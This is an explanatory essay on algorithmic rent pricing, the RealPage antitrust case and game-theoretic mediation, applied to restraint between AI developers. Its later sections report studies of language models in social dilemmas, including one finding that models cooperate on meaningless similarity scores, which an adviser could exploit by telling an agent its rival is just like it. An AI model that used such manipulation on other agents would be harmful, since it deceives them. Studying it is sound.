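RealPage earns money by selling software, so its goal is not necessarily high rents. In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, Harrington (2022) asks what pricing rule such a supplier would choose if firms decided independently whether to buy. The most a firm will pay is the difference between its profits with and without the software, so the supplier tries to make that difference as large as possible.

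The results below are for the rent example, which assumes many landlords, all but one of whom use the software. That one landlord cannot observe demand and charges the same rent in both states.

| Pricing rule | Rent, weak demand | Rent, strong demand | Profit with software | Profit without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each landlord separately | 3 | 5 | 34 | 32 |
| Best for the supplier's fees | 2.5 | 5.5 | 34.25 | 32 |
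| Best for all landlords jointly | 4.5 | 7.5 | 38.25 | 40.5 |

If the supplier recommended the cartel's rents, it would lose its customers, because a landlord could earn more by refusing the software and undercutting everyone who used it. The supplier instead keeps the average rent at 4 and makes rents vary more with demand. Harrington finds that this greater variation still harms consumers, especially when the firms' products are similar.

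In that model, firms that buy the software have to use its prices. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, let firms reject the recommended prices, as landlords could. A landlord advised to charge 5.5 when demand is strong would do slightly better that month by charging about 5.1. It follows the advice because the supplier would otherwise refuse to serve it again. This threat works only if landlords care about the future. If they did not, they would follow the advice only when it matched the rents they would have chosen on their own, 3 and 5.

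The outcome changes if firms agree to adopt the software together and the supplier works for their joint profit. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, argues that such a supplier would be an unusually good cartel manager. It can tailor the collusive price to each part of the market, check compliance in the price data its clients send, and cut off clients who disobey. He had already warned in a 2022 article that a supplier whose fee depended on rivals' profits could play this role.

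A supplier that gives better advice can also sustain a stronger cartel, because a firm that leaves to undercut the others loses the advice. Suppose the supplier in the example charges no fee and landlords that adopt the software must follow it. It can then raise the average rent from 4 to about 5.4 before any landlord prefers to leave. If demand varied only between 11 and 13, the software would be less valuable, and the limit would be about 4.5. An adviser on AI risk could similarly give companies that keep to restraint something they would miss if they left, such as good safety research.

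Harrington (2025), in *An economic test for an unlawful agreement to adopt a third-party's pricing algorithm*, uses the theory to derive a test for coordinated adoption. The average price that users of the software charge should rise with the number of users if firms coordinate adoption, but should not depend on that number if they adopt independently. Calder-Wang and Kim found that users' rents rose with the share of buildings using the same software, which suggests coordination, although differences in costs could produce the same pattern. A defendant in a lawsuit over this kind of software had previously retained Harrington, a possible conflict of interest that he and Ortner disclose.

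Judges have also struggled to explain what kept landlords in the arrangement. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court in the renters' case against RealPage found that the alleged conduct, keeping rents above market levels while vacancies rose, would have been irrational without collusion. But the court noted that landlords had joined at different times, had not handed over all pricing decisions, and had no enforcement mechanism. In Harrington and Ortner's model, the threat of losing the service would be enough to enforce the arrangement, but the model is not evidence that RealPage made that threat.

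### Full buildings and gas stations

Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that landlords gain little from coordinating. They consider Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate the best available and note that it is only about 1.5 percent of rent, while cartels typically overcharge by more than 10 percent. They attribute the difference to limited capacity. Average occupancy was 94.3 percent in February 2026, and a nearly full building cannot take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent, so landlords have less competition to suppress.

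They add that the software may even lower rents. A landlord that can see when rivals have empty apartments may cut its own rent then. A landlord with better forecasts also has less reason to keep apartments empty while it waits for a tenant who will pay more. Froeb and Tschantz, two of the four authors, have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

The effect might be small because capacity is limited, but that does not mean there was none. Calder-Wang and Kim's model also partly accounts for limited capacity by having a building's costs rise steeply as it fills up. Restraint may even be easier to maintain when buildings are nearly full, because a landlord with few empty apartments gains little by undercutting its rivals.

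Gas stations have no such limit, and the estimated effect there is much larger. Doane and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, which found that pricing algorithms raised German stations' margins by about 28 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted one. Assad and colleagues did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing. Calder-Wang and Kim note that prices did not rise where a station had no local competitor. If the algorithms had only been better at finding profitable prices, they would probably have raised prices there too. This suggests that the algorithms weakened competition, but not necessarily through shared advice, since algorithms might also learn separately not to undercut each other.

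### The settlement

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a proposed settlement on November 24, 2025. Its main terms remove much of what made the software a shared adviser.

- When it recommends a rent, the software may use only the owner's own private data and public data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on other private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
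- Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on private data may not distinguish areas smaller than the whole country.
- RealPage may not survey landlords for private data or help them discuss pricing strategies based on such data.
- It may not hinder landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and any limits on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
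- A monitor will oversee compliance for three years, and the government may extend this by up to 18 months.

RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, denied any wrongdoing and said the company had settled to avoid long litigation, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

A federal judge still has to approve the settlement. In February 2026, AAI, a nonprofit that promotes competition, asked the government in its *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) to explain how the terms would significantly limit the sharing of private data. Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, reported on May 1 that the government had defended the deal in court as a full solution. The judgment was apparently still awaiting approval on July 6, when the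 Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the landlord Willow Bridge, another defendant, referred to the entry of the RealPage judgment as a future event. RealPage must follow the terms in the meantime.

Cases against landlords have moved faster. On March 2, the judge approved a settlement with Greystar, the largest US apartment manager (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). In June, MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reported that another landlord, LivCor, had settled with nine states for $7 million.

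### From rents to dangerous steps

The rent studies make it plausible that rivals can restrain themselves through a common adviser, even if it has no legal power over them and they never negotiate directly. The studies also suggest that it matters whether rivals use the same adviser, since Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of coordination among landlords using the same pricing product but not between users of the two different products. Four features of the rental market make restraint easier there than it would be in AI development.

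Landlords set rents repeatedly. Most leases last a year, and a large manager always has apartments coming vacant, so it can try the software's advice on a few of them and see how the market responds. Any retaliation can also begin soon after a violation. Two AI developers, by contrast, may face a decision about a particular dangerous step only once or twice.

Rents are also easy to observe. Landlords advertise them, and the pricing software receives the signed leases, so it can compare the rent it recommended with the rent each client charged. But a company's training runs are private, so an AI adviser would learn of a violation only if the company disclosed it or an inspector found it.

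Most importantly, a landlord can reverse a mistake. If it keeps its rent at 6 while its rivals charge 4, it earns 24 instead of 32, and it can cut the rent when the next apartment comes vacant. A developer that holds back alone could lose its position permanently, and if its rival's step goes badly, neither may get another chance. The high rate at which managers accepted RealPage's recommendations is therefore a poor guide to how often developers would accept advice to stop.

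Coordination on higher rents can also survive when many landlords are outside the arrangement. Only about a quarter of the buildings in Calder-Wang and Kim's data used any pricing software, and Calder-Wang and Kim expect the landlords of the other buildings to have raised rents in response. An AI developer outside a restraint arrangement might instead speed up to take advantage of the others' delay, and one such developer could be enough to cause the harm.

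An adviser on AI restraint would benefit from several things that the settlement takes away from RealPage, especially current private data from every rival. The settlement allows landlords to accept recommendations automatically only if each sets its own limits. An adviser on AI restraint might benefit from a stronger version, in which both developers commit themselves to automatic acceptance, so that neither has to wonder whether the other will follow the advice.

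## When the adviser decides for both sides

Automatic acceptance prevents a developer that has bound itself from hearing the advice and then ignoring it, but this is not enough to secure restraint in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the adviser will recommend restraint to both developers, and each decides beforehand whether to bind itself. If A binds itself, B can refuse to do the same, proceed, and get 3 instead of 2. A has the same incentive to refuse, so neither binds itself.

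Game theorists call advice that players would accept in advance a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is a set of probabilities over recommendations such that no player gains by refusing the advice before hearing it and taking one fixed action, provided the others follow theirs. For each player and each fixed action t, the condition is

Σ p(s, x) × [u(s, x) − u(t, x)] ≥ 0.

This looks like the obedience constraint, but it sums over every recommendation s the player might receive as well as every x. The condition is usually easier to meet, since a player may accept bad advice on some occasions to get good advice on others.

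With only two actions, a developer that refuses the advice and always proceeds departs from it only when the advice is "restrain", so the condition reduces to the obedience constraint for "restrain". Committing early therefore adds nothing in any of the three games of restraint, although it could help developers that choose among several speeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the joint rush is still the only coarse correlated equilibrium.

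### A mediator that acts

B could profit from refusing because the adviser did the same thing for A either way. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) studied a stronger intermediary, which they called a mediator. It asks the players for the right to act on their behalf and commits in advance to how it will use that right. It can't force anyone to delegate, and a player that doesn't can still take any action.

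*Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (Tennenholtz) describes a simple contract for the prisoner's dilemma. If both players delegate, the mediator chooses restraint for both. If only one delegates, the mediator chooses to proceed for that player. Delegating becomes a third action, and a developer's payoffs are now as follows, laid out as in *Group Dominant Strategies* (Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz) for a similar game.

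| | Rival restrains | Rival proceeds | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Proceed | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the rival acts for itself, the mediator proceeds for the developer, which gets the same payoff as if it had proceeded on its own. If the rival delegates, the developer gets 2 by delegating too but only 1 by proceeding, because the mediator would then proceed for the rival. Delegating is therefore never worse than proceeding and sometimes better, and it is better than restraining without the mediator whatever the rival does.

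It is an equilibrium for both developers to delegate, and they could not both do better by changing their choices together. It is also an equilibrium for both to proceed, because a developer that is certain its rival will proceed gets a payoff of 1 whether it delegates or proceeds. But if it sees any chance that the rival will delegate, it should delegate.

An adviser that only recommends cannot achieve coordinated restraint, because restraint is strictly dominated. The mediator solves this problem by making one developer's restraint depend on the other's decision to delegate. It needs to know who has delegated, but it doesn't need to observe what anyone does.

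The same contract removes the main difficulty in the stag hunt. A developer that delegates gets 8 if its rival restrains by hand, 7 if the rival proceeds and 9 if the rival delegates. If it proceeds, it gets 8, 7 and 7 in the same three cases. A developer choosing between delegating and proceeding no longer has to be 7/8 sure that its rival will restrain, because both choices give it 7 if the rival proceeds.

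In chicken, a mediator can make joint restraint happen every time, while the best adviser achieves it 43 percent of the time. The mediator restrains for both developers if both delegate, and if only one delegates, it proceeds for that developer with a probability of at least 2/9. A developer that stays out and proceeds then averages at most 7 (7/9 of 9), which is no more than it would get by delegating. This threat to proceed is dangerous because carrying it out against a rival that proceeds causes the joint rush that both most want to avoid.

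All these contracts require a mediator that will take the dangerous step for one client when the other stays out. An AI model trained never to assist with a reckless training run could not fill this role. If it chose restraint for a lone delegator too, the rival could stay out, proceed, and get a payoff of 3.

The mediator also needs real control over the action. If a company signs the contract and then secretly starts the training run itself, it gets 3 again. Delegating therefore has to mean giving up something like the ability to start the run, perhaps through secure hardware.

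A mediator with money could leave the decisions to the developers. In the stag hunt, it could promise slightly more than 7 to any developer that restrains alone. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, so both would restrain and the mediator would never have to pay. Tennenholtz reports that promises can secure an outcome without payment if and only if the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, so the mediator would have to pay each developer at least 1 every time both restrained.

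With three or more developers, the mediator needs a rule for when some of them don't delegate. Suppose there are three developers, and each gets 1 if nobody restrains. Each one that restrains loses 1 and creates a benefit of 2, which all three share equally. If all three restrain, each gets 2. If only two restrain, they get 4/3 each and the third gets 7/3. If the mediator restrains for those who delegate whenever at least two do, two developers will delegate and the third will stay out to get 7/3 instead of 2. A mediator that restrains only if all three delegate works better, because a developer that stays out then gets 1 instead of 2.

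Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained software agents and mediators on a three-player game of this kind and found the same pattern. Their naive mediator formed a coalition of two, which the third agent exploited, while a mediator trained under an added constraint reached the best outcome for all three. Under an all-or-nothing contract, however, one company that refuses to sign can end restraint for everybody.

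### Programs that read each other

Two developers could get the same effect without a mediator if each handed its decision to a program that could read the other's program. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions. One program that works in the prisoner's dilemma compares its own text with that of the rival's program, then restrains if the two are identical and proceeds if they are not.

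If both developers submit this program, both restrain and get 2. If one developer submits anything else, the texts differ, so its rival's program proceeds and the developer that switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

Tennenholtz proved the much more general result that programs of this type can support any combination of strategies that gives each player at least its threat point, the payoff the others can hold it down to. Repeated play makes a similar range of outcomes possible, but here the players meet only once. They don't need later rounds to punish a cheat, because the programs detect the cheating before anyone acts.

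Comparing texts is fragile because two programs that behave identically but differ by one blank line would both proceed. More flexible conditions can fail in other ways. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of two shops that each promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma promise to match each other, they can keep their promises either by both holding back or by both rushing.

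Both sides rushing also remains an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that a program can ignore its input and always take the same action, so every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes is also a program equilibrium.

Companies that use AI could apply the identical-text rule by agreeing on one open-weight model and one set of instructions, giving each company's copy control of that company's decision, and comparing fingerprints of the files. This would be much easier than having one large model read and understand another.

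### How language models use mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether language models cooperate when such arrangements are available. It used six models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen, and told each to maximize its own points. The models played four social dilemmas, games in which players who each pursue their own interest all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. The others were a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price.

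Every model played every other model, making more than 50,000 decisions in all. In the scores below, 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with detailed histories | 0.23 | – |
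| Reputation, with simple histories | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Under repetition, the same players had an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, they met new partners and saw records of those partners' past behavior. Contracts let players agree on payments that depended on their actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, if a contract requires anyone who proceeds to pay the other player slightly more than 1, restraint is the better choice whatever the other player does.

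In Tewolde and colleagues' study, each model proposed a mediator, and the players then voted on the proposals. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating to the proposed mediator was an equilibrium 80 to 89 percent of the time. The rate was about 22 percent lower in the other two games.

Much of mediation's shortfall came from the weaker models. Claude and both versions of Gemini scored around 0.86, while GPT-4o scored 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that delegating was the best choice but still chose at random, to stay unpredictable.

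These results are encouraging for a mediator between AI agents because the models cooperated out of self-interest. Without any arrangement, nearly all defected every time. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all the arrangements. The high scores after selection come from populations that started with a mixture of models, many already willing to delegate. They don't show that rivals who all distrust a mediator would start using one. The models could also take for granted that the mediator would act as promised.

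A single agent acting for several parties can have practical advantages too. *Worse Together* (2026) compared one coordinator serving several users with separate agents for each user in four simulated environments. The separate agents often did worse, partly because they stopped participating, left work unfinished or failed to pass on requests. Which arrangement did better, and by how much, depended on the model and the environment.

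### When the adviser is the player

A mediator follows a contract that its clients have read, but an AI provider might choose its own strategy for its clients. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the providers as the players. In its model, a large population of clients plays the same game in many separate groups. Each provider tells its clients what to do and tries to maximize their average payoff. Nobody knows which provider is advising the other clients in a group.

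If every provider serves only one side of the game, the possible outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. But a provider that serves both sides has to consider the harm its clients do to each other.

Shaki and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. One provider serves 90 percent of the clients on each side, and another serves the other 10 percent. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells all its clients to defect.

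- A client of the large provider meets another of its clients 90 percent of the time and a defector 10 percent of the time. It averages 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3.
- A client of the small provider meets a cooperator 90 percent of the time and another defector 10 percent of the time. It averages 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

The large provider cannot improve on this by telling its clients to defect, because they would then average −4. It knows that the small provider's clients are exploiting its own clients, but it can't tell which of its clients are facing them.

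In the prisoner's dilemma from the first table, a developer that restrains lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its opponent's by 2. If a provider advises a share p of all developers, a client's opponent is also a client with probability p, so restraint raises the clients' total payoff when 2p is greater than 1. A provider with more than half of the market therefore recommends restraint, and one with less than half recommends proceeding. The large provider's clients then receive, on average, exactly 1 less than the small provider's clients.

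This arrangement would probably not last if clients could switch. Each client would do better with the smaller provider, and once the larger one had lost half the market, it would stop recommending restraint. Shaki and colleagues hold the market shares fixed and acknowledge that switching would change the model. The disadvantage of size also depends on the game. When players are rewarded for matching the majority's action, the larger provider's clients do better.

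Repeated play makes cooperation possible between the providers too. Shaki and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient providers can sustain almost any feasible payoffs, as long as each gets more than the others could limit it to. They do so in an approximate equilibrium, meaning that a provider might still gain a very small amount by deviating.

The hard part of the proof is working out whom to punish. Providers can see that too many clients defected, but not who advised them. They therefore inspect one provider at a time. The provider under inspection makes test moves at secret, random times. If a different provider is cheating often, some of its cheating will coincide with a test, and the combined change in behavior will be larger than the inspected provider could have caused alone. The providers then clear the inspected provider and move on to the next one. If the changes are small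 enough for the inspected provider to have caused them but happen more often than its tests should, the others punish it for a fixed period.

All these results assume that clients obey, which in effect means they have already delegated the decision to the adviser. Shaki and colleagues defend the assumption by citing evidence that people often follow AI advice even against their own judgment, and note that many clients may be software agents with little independent reasoning. The assumption is much less plausible for companies making an important decision. A client told to "restrain" in a single prisoner's dilemma always gains by disobeying, and the players in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment soon learned to disregard advice of that kind.

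### "If I follow, you follow"

Managers who keep the decision for themselves might still find a reason to follow the model's advice. They could argue that the other company has asked the same model and will follow or ignore its advice just as they do. If that were right, restraint would yield 2 and proceeding 1, so the prisoner's dilemma would disappear.

Philosophers know this kind of argument from Newcomb's problem. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested a version in which box A always contains $1 and box B contains either $3 or nothing. A person can take both boxes or only box B. An AI system has supposedly already predicted the choice, and box B contains the $3 only if the system predicted that the person would take only box B. Taking both boxes yields $1 more whatever box B contains. Yet if the predictor is good, people who take only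 box B usually leave with $3, and people who take both usually leave with $1.

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. The developers' payoffs have the same structure. A developer gets 1 if it proceeds, like the dollar in box A, and 2 if its rival restrains, like the money in box B. Adding whichever of these apply gives each of the four payoffs in the table. The rival's choice corresponds to the prediction, because a developer cannot change it, but the two may be similar enough that the developer's own choice is evidence of its rival's.

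Causal decision theory judges an action by what it brings about. The developer's choice has no effect on the rival's, so proceeding is worth 1 more in either case. Lewis himself took this view. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what a person should expect after learning that they have taken it. Let a be the probability that the rival restrains if the developer restrains, and b the probability that the rival restrains if the developer proceeds. Restraining is then worth 2a and proceeding is worth 1 + 2b, so an evidential reasoner restrains if

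a − b ≥ 1/2.

The rival's restraint must therefore be at least 50 percentage points more likely if the developer restrains. A high rate of agreement isn't enough, because a rival that restrains 95 percent of the time whatever the developer does will usually agree with a developer that restrains, but a − b is zero, so the evidential reasoner proceeds too. Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality is the extreme case, with a equal to 1 and b equal to 0. He argued in *Metamagical Themas* (1985) that perfectly rational players in the same position must reach the same conclusion, so each should choose as if choosing for both.

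A shared adviser makes both companies likely to receive the same advice, but this helps the argument less than it seems to, because the managers have already read the advice when they decide whether to follow it. The argument still depends on whether one company's decision to follow the advice is evidence that the other will follow it too. Two boards with different investors, lawyers and fears could easily read the same advice and act differently.

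The argument is stronger if copies of one model make the final decisions. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which nine copies of one of Anthropic's Haiku models, given identical prompts, had to choose between two services. In all 24 runs of one condition, all nine chose the same service. They completed six jobs but could have completed eight by splitting up correctly. Matching choices were harmful there, but in a prisoner's dilemma the same tendency would give each copy good evidence about the other's choice.

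Correlated equilibrium does not support the managers' argument in either case. A developer can infer from its own advice what its rival has probably been told, and therefore what an obedient rival will do, but it cannot assume that disobeying would make the rival more likely to disobey. The obedience constraint multiplies the payoffs from obeying and disobeying by the same probability p(s, x), so the rival's action stays fixed while the developer compares its options. The evidential argument uses different probabilities for obeying and disobeying. A developer may have philosophical reasons to do that, but it is then using a different theory of rational choice. If its rival reasons causally, the developer will restrain alone and get 0.

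### Cooperation between similar agents

Similarity can support cooperation without evidential reasoning if the players commit to a policy first. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each player submits a policy whose only input is a number, a noisy measure of how different the two policies are. In the main example, each player chooses a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

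If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9. Its policy now defects 20 percent of the time, but the two policies also look less alike, so the rival's policy defects 10 percent of the time. In the example, defecting is worth 1 and the rival's cooperation is worth 3, so the player gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from the rival's. With the developers' payoffs, the rival's cooperation is worth 2, so the gain and loss cancel.

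A causal reasoner can accept this arrangement because changing its policy changes the input to the rival's policy. But the arrangement needs a trustworthy measure of how similar the two policies are, and always defecting remains an equilibrium. When Oesterheld and colleagues trained randomly initialized policies against each other, the policies generally learned to defect. Pretraining them to cooperate with copies of themselves led to partial cooperation.

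Many language models respond to similarity without any such commitment. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Six of them always defected at 0 percent and switched to always cooperating between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that the other player was a separate decision maker it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent and not at all at 100 percent. The models appealed to superrationality more often in their written reasoning as the score rose.

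Some models were bad at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, but Gemini and Claude still cooperated when it was high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized those scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. When models rated their own similarity to others, they often gave high scores to models that answered quite differently. An adviser or a rival could exploit this by telling an agent that the other side is just like it.

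### People who think an AI has predicted them

People can also treat an AI system as evidence about their own choices when they have little reason to. In Naito and Shirado's first study, 41 percent of participants took only box B when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel had determined the contents. In the second, 42 to 45 percent did so with the AI and 15 percent with a random process. None of the studies, which involved 1,305 people in total, used real AI predictions.

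Taking only box B was hard to justify even on evidential grounds. If the predictor is right with probability r, taking only box B is worth 3r and taking both boxes is worth 1 + 3(1 − r), so taking only box B is at least as good only if r is at least 2/3. Participants in the second study estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62 percent on average. Those who took one box and those who took both gave similar estimates, so they seem to have differed in how they reasoned from them.

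In another of the studies, the experimenters revealed the supposed prediction after each of five rounds. Of the people the AI always predicted would take both boxes, 31 percent still took only box B in the last round.

These participants chose between boxes and had no rival, so the rates cannot predict how often managers would hold back. But the studies make it plausible that some managers would treat a shared AI model as a link between their choice and their rival's, even without evidence that the link exists. That might produce some restraint, but a company could not safely rely on it, since more than half of the participants took both boxes. Companies that want their rival's restraint to depend on their own could instead sign the mediator's contract, under which one company's withdrawal causes the mediator to proceed for the other.

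## Telling the adviser the truth and trusting what it says

An adviser can help two developers more if it knows how advanced each one is and what each would do if talks failed. Usually only the developer knows these things about itself, and it may gain by lying about them. Each developer must also decide whether to believe what the adviser says, and that decision depends partly on who built the adviser.

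### Adding honesty to obedience

Suppose the developers are playing chicken with the earlier payoffs, except that A has a 25 percent chance of being "ready". A ready developer has prepared so well that a joint rush gives it 4 instead of 0, so it proceeds whatever B does. Only A knows whether it is ready.

Suppose an adviser asks developer A whether it is ready and believes the answer. If A says no, the adviser tosses a coin to decide which developer proceeds, and A's average payoff is 6. If A says yes, the adviser tells developer B to hold back so that the two don't collide. An unready A will therefore say it is ready, because it can then proceed alone every time and get 9.

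The adviser can remove this temptation by telling B to proceed a third of the time when A claims to be ready. An unready A that lies and proceeds then has a two-thirds chance of getting 9 and otherwise gets 0, for an average of 6, the same as it gets by telling the truth. If A is ready, it gets 7 1/3 by saying so and 6 1/2 by denying it, so it does better by telling the truth. But with this rule, both developers rush in a third of the cases in which A is ready, or about 8 percent of all cases.

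B must not find out what A reported. When B hears "proceed", it can be 82 percent sure that A will restrain, well above the 60 percent it needs to follow that advice. If B knew that A had claimed to be ready, B would restrain, and A would again benefit from lying.

This arrangement is a communication equilibrium, a concept that Forges (1986), in *An Approach to Communication Equilibrium*, developed from Myerson's work. Every player does best by reporting honestly and then following the advice, provided the others do the same. For a player with private information θ, any false report θ′ and any rule d for responding to advice, the condition is

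Σ π(τ | θ) p(s, x | θ, τ) × u(s, x, θ, τ) ≥ Σ π(τ | θ) p(s, x | θ′, τ) × u(d(s), x, θ, τ).

Here τ is the rival's private information, π(τ | θ) is the probability the player attaches to it, and p is the chance that the adviser recommends s to the player and x to the rival after hearing their reports. Both sums run over every τ, s and x. The left side is the player's payoff from being honest and obedient. The right side is the payoff from lying, disobeying, or both. Doing both can raise the player's payoff even when neither does alone. Myerson points out in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* that the condition reduces to Aumann's correlated equilibrium when nobody has private information.

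### When a go-between adds nothing

Political scientists have studied the same problem in mediation between hostile states. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) gives an example in which country 1 demands a share of a territory worth 1, and country 2 either accepts or fights. War reduces country 1's payoff by 0.1 and country 2's by either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal odds. Only country 2 knows which.

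If country 1 has a 40 percent chance of winning a war, country 2 will always accept a demand for 0.5, but it will accept a demand for 0.9 only if war would cost it 0.5. Country 1 gets an average of 0.6 from the larger demand, so it makes that demand, and war follows half the time.

A mediator could ask country 2 what war would cost it. If the mediator tells country 1 the answer, country 2 will claim low costs even when its costs are high, because that lets it keep 0.5 of the territory instead of 0.1. If the mediator doesn't tell country 1, country 1 learns nothing and makes the same gamble as before.

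Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that any outcome two sides can reach through a mediator is one they could also reach by talking directly, whatever the mediator's preferences and however many private meetings it holds. The proof assumes that each side's secret is only about its own costs or resolve, that neither side has to accept a settlement worse for it than war, and that the mediator knows only what the two sides tell it.

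The two sides can even generate the mediator's random draws themselves. Each announces a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and keep the fractional part of the sum. Neither can bias the result as long as the other's number is random. The theorem does not cover games such as chicken, where Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that a correlation device can help.

They also reanalyzed data on 688 disputes between states and found that mediators who only relayed information and had no source of their own had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. Their example of a mediator with its own source is Robert Gates, who in 1990 showed Indian and Pakistani leaders the results of American intelligence and war games. News reports and internet sources do not count as such a source, since both sides can already read them. By that standard, a language model that knows only public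 text has little to offer as a go-between, unless it finds something in that text that the companies' analysts missed. An adviser that had tested both companies' systems would have much more to offer.

### Why a mediator might blur the truth

A mediator can sometimes get an honest answer by passing on only part of it. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) describes a game of Myerson's with a sender and a receiver. The sender knows whether the state is A or B. The receiver thinks both are equally likely and chooses X, Y or Z. The sender's payoff comes first.

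| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| State B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

If messages always arrive, a sender who honestly reports state B gets a payoff of 0, because the receiver chooses Z. Claiming state A instead would lead the receiver to choose X and give the sender 1, so the receiver can't trust any report and chooses the safe action, Y.

Now suppose the only messenger is a pigeon that gets shot down half the time, and the sender releases it only in state A. If it arrives, the receiver chooses X. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver still sees a one-third chance of state A, so Y is as good as any other choice. A sender in state B now prefers to stay silent, because silence leads to Y and a payoff of 2. The lost pigeons raise the receiver's average payoff from 2 to 2.25 and the sender's from 1 to 1.5.

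*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows that a mediator can use this kind of doubt to prevent wars. Two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and each is privately strong or weak. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize and each side has a 40 percent chance of being strong. Evenly matched sides get 0.4 each from fighting, while a strong side gets 0.6 against a weak one, which gets 0.2. A strong side would refuse an equal split, since fighting gives it 0.52 on average. The model's formulas give these chances of war.

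| Arrangement | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| Offer everyone an equal split, with no talks | 64% |
| Direct talks in which both sides are honest | 13% |
| A mediator that can only recommend | 10% |
| An arbitrator that can enforce its decisions | 10% |

The mediator meets each side separately. If both report being weak, it proposes an equal split. If one reports being strong and the other weak, it proposes 60–40 three quarters of the time and an equal split otherwise. If both report being strong, it proposes an equal split 37.5 percent of the time and otherwise walks away, which leads to war. The risk of war stops weak sides from claiming to be strong.

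A strong side that receives an equal offer thinks its opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong. Fighting would then give it 0.5 on average, no more than the offer, so it accepts. If it knew the opponent was weak, it would fight. Direct talks would reveal the weakness, so they need a greater risk of war to keep both sides honest.

Hörner and colleagues attribute the difference from Fey and Ramsay's result to the kind of secret involved. In Fey and Ramsay's model, a country hides how much war would hurt it, whereas in Hörner and colleagues' model it hides its strength, which also determines what its opponent would get from fighting. AI developers have secrets of both kinds. An adviser may learn nothing useful by asking a company how much a delay would hurt it, but could learn more by asking how close the company is to a decisive lead, since that also affects the rival's prospects.

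The mediator has to be willing to walk away from a dispute it could settle. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, objected that mediators in this kind of theory are automatons, and that a real mediator who wanted peace would never deliberately let a war start. Hörner and colleagues concede that without a commitment to walk away, mediation may be no better than direct talks. Software that follows a published rule is an automaton, so it escapes Kydd's objection. But a language model trained to avoid harm might make one more proposal instead of quitting, and companies that expected this would exaggerate their strength.

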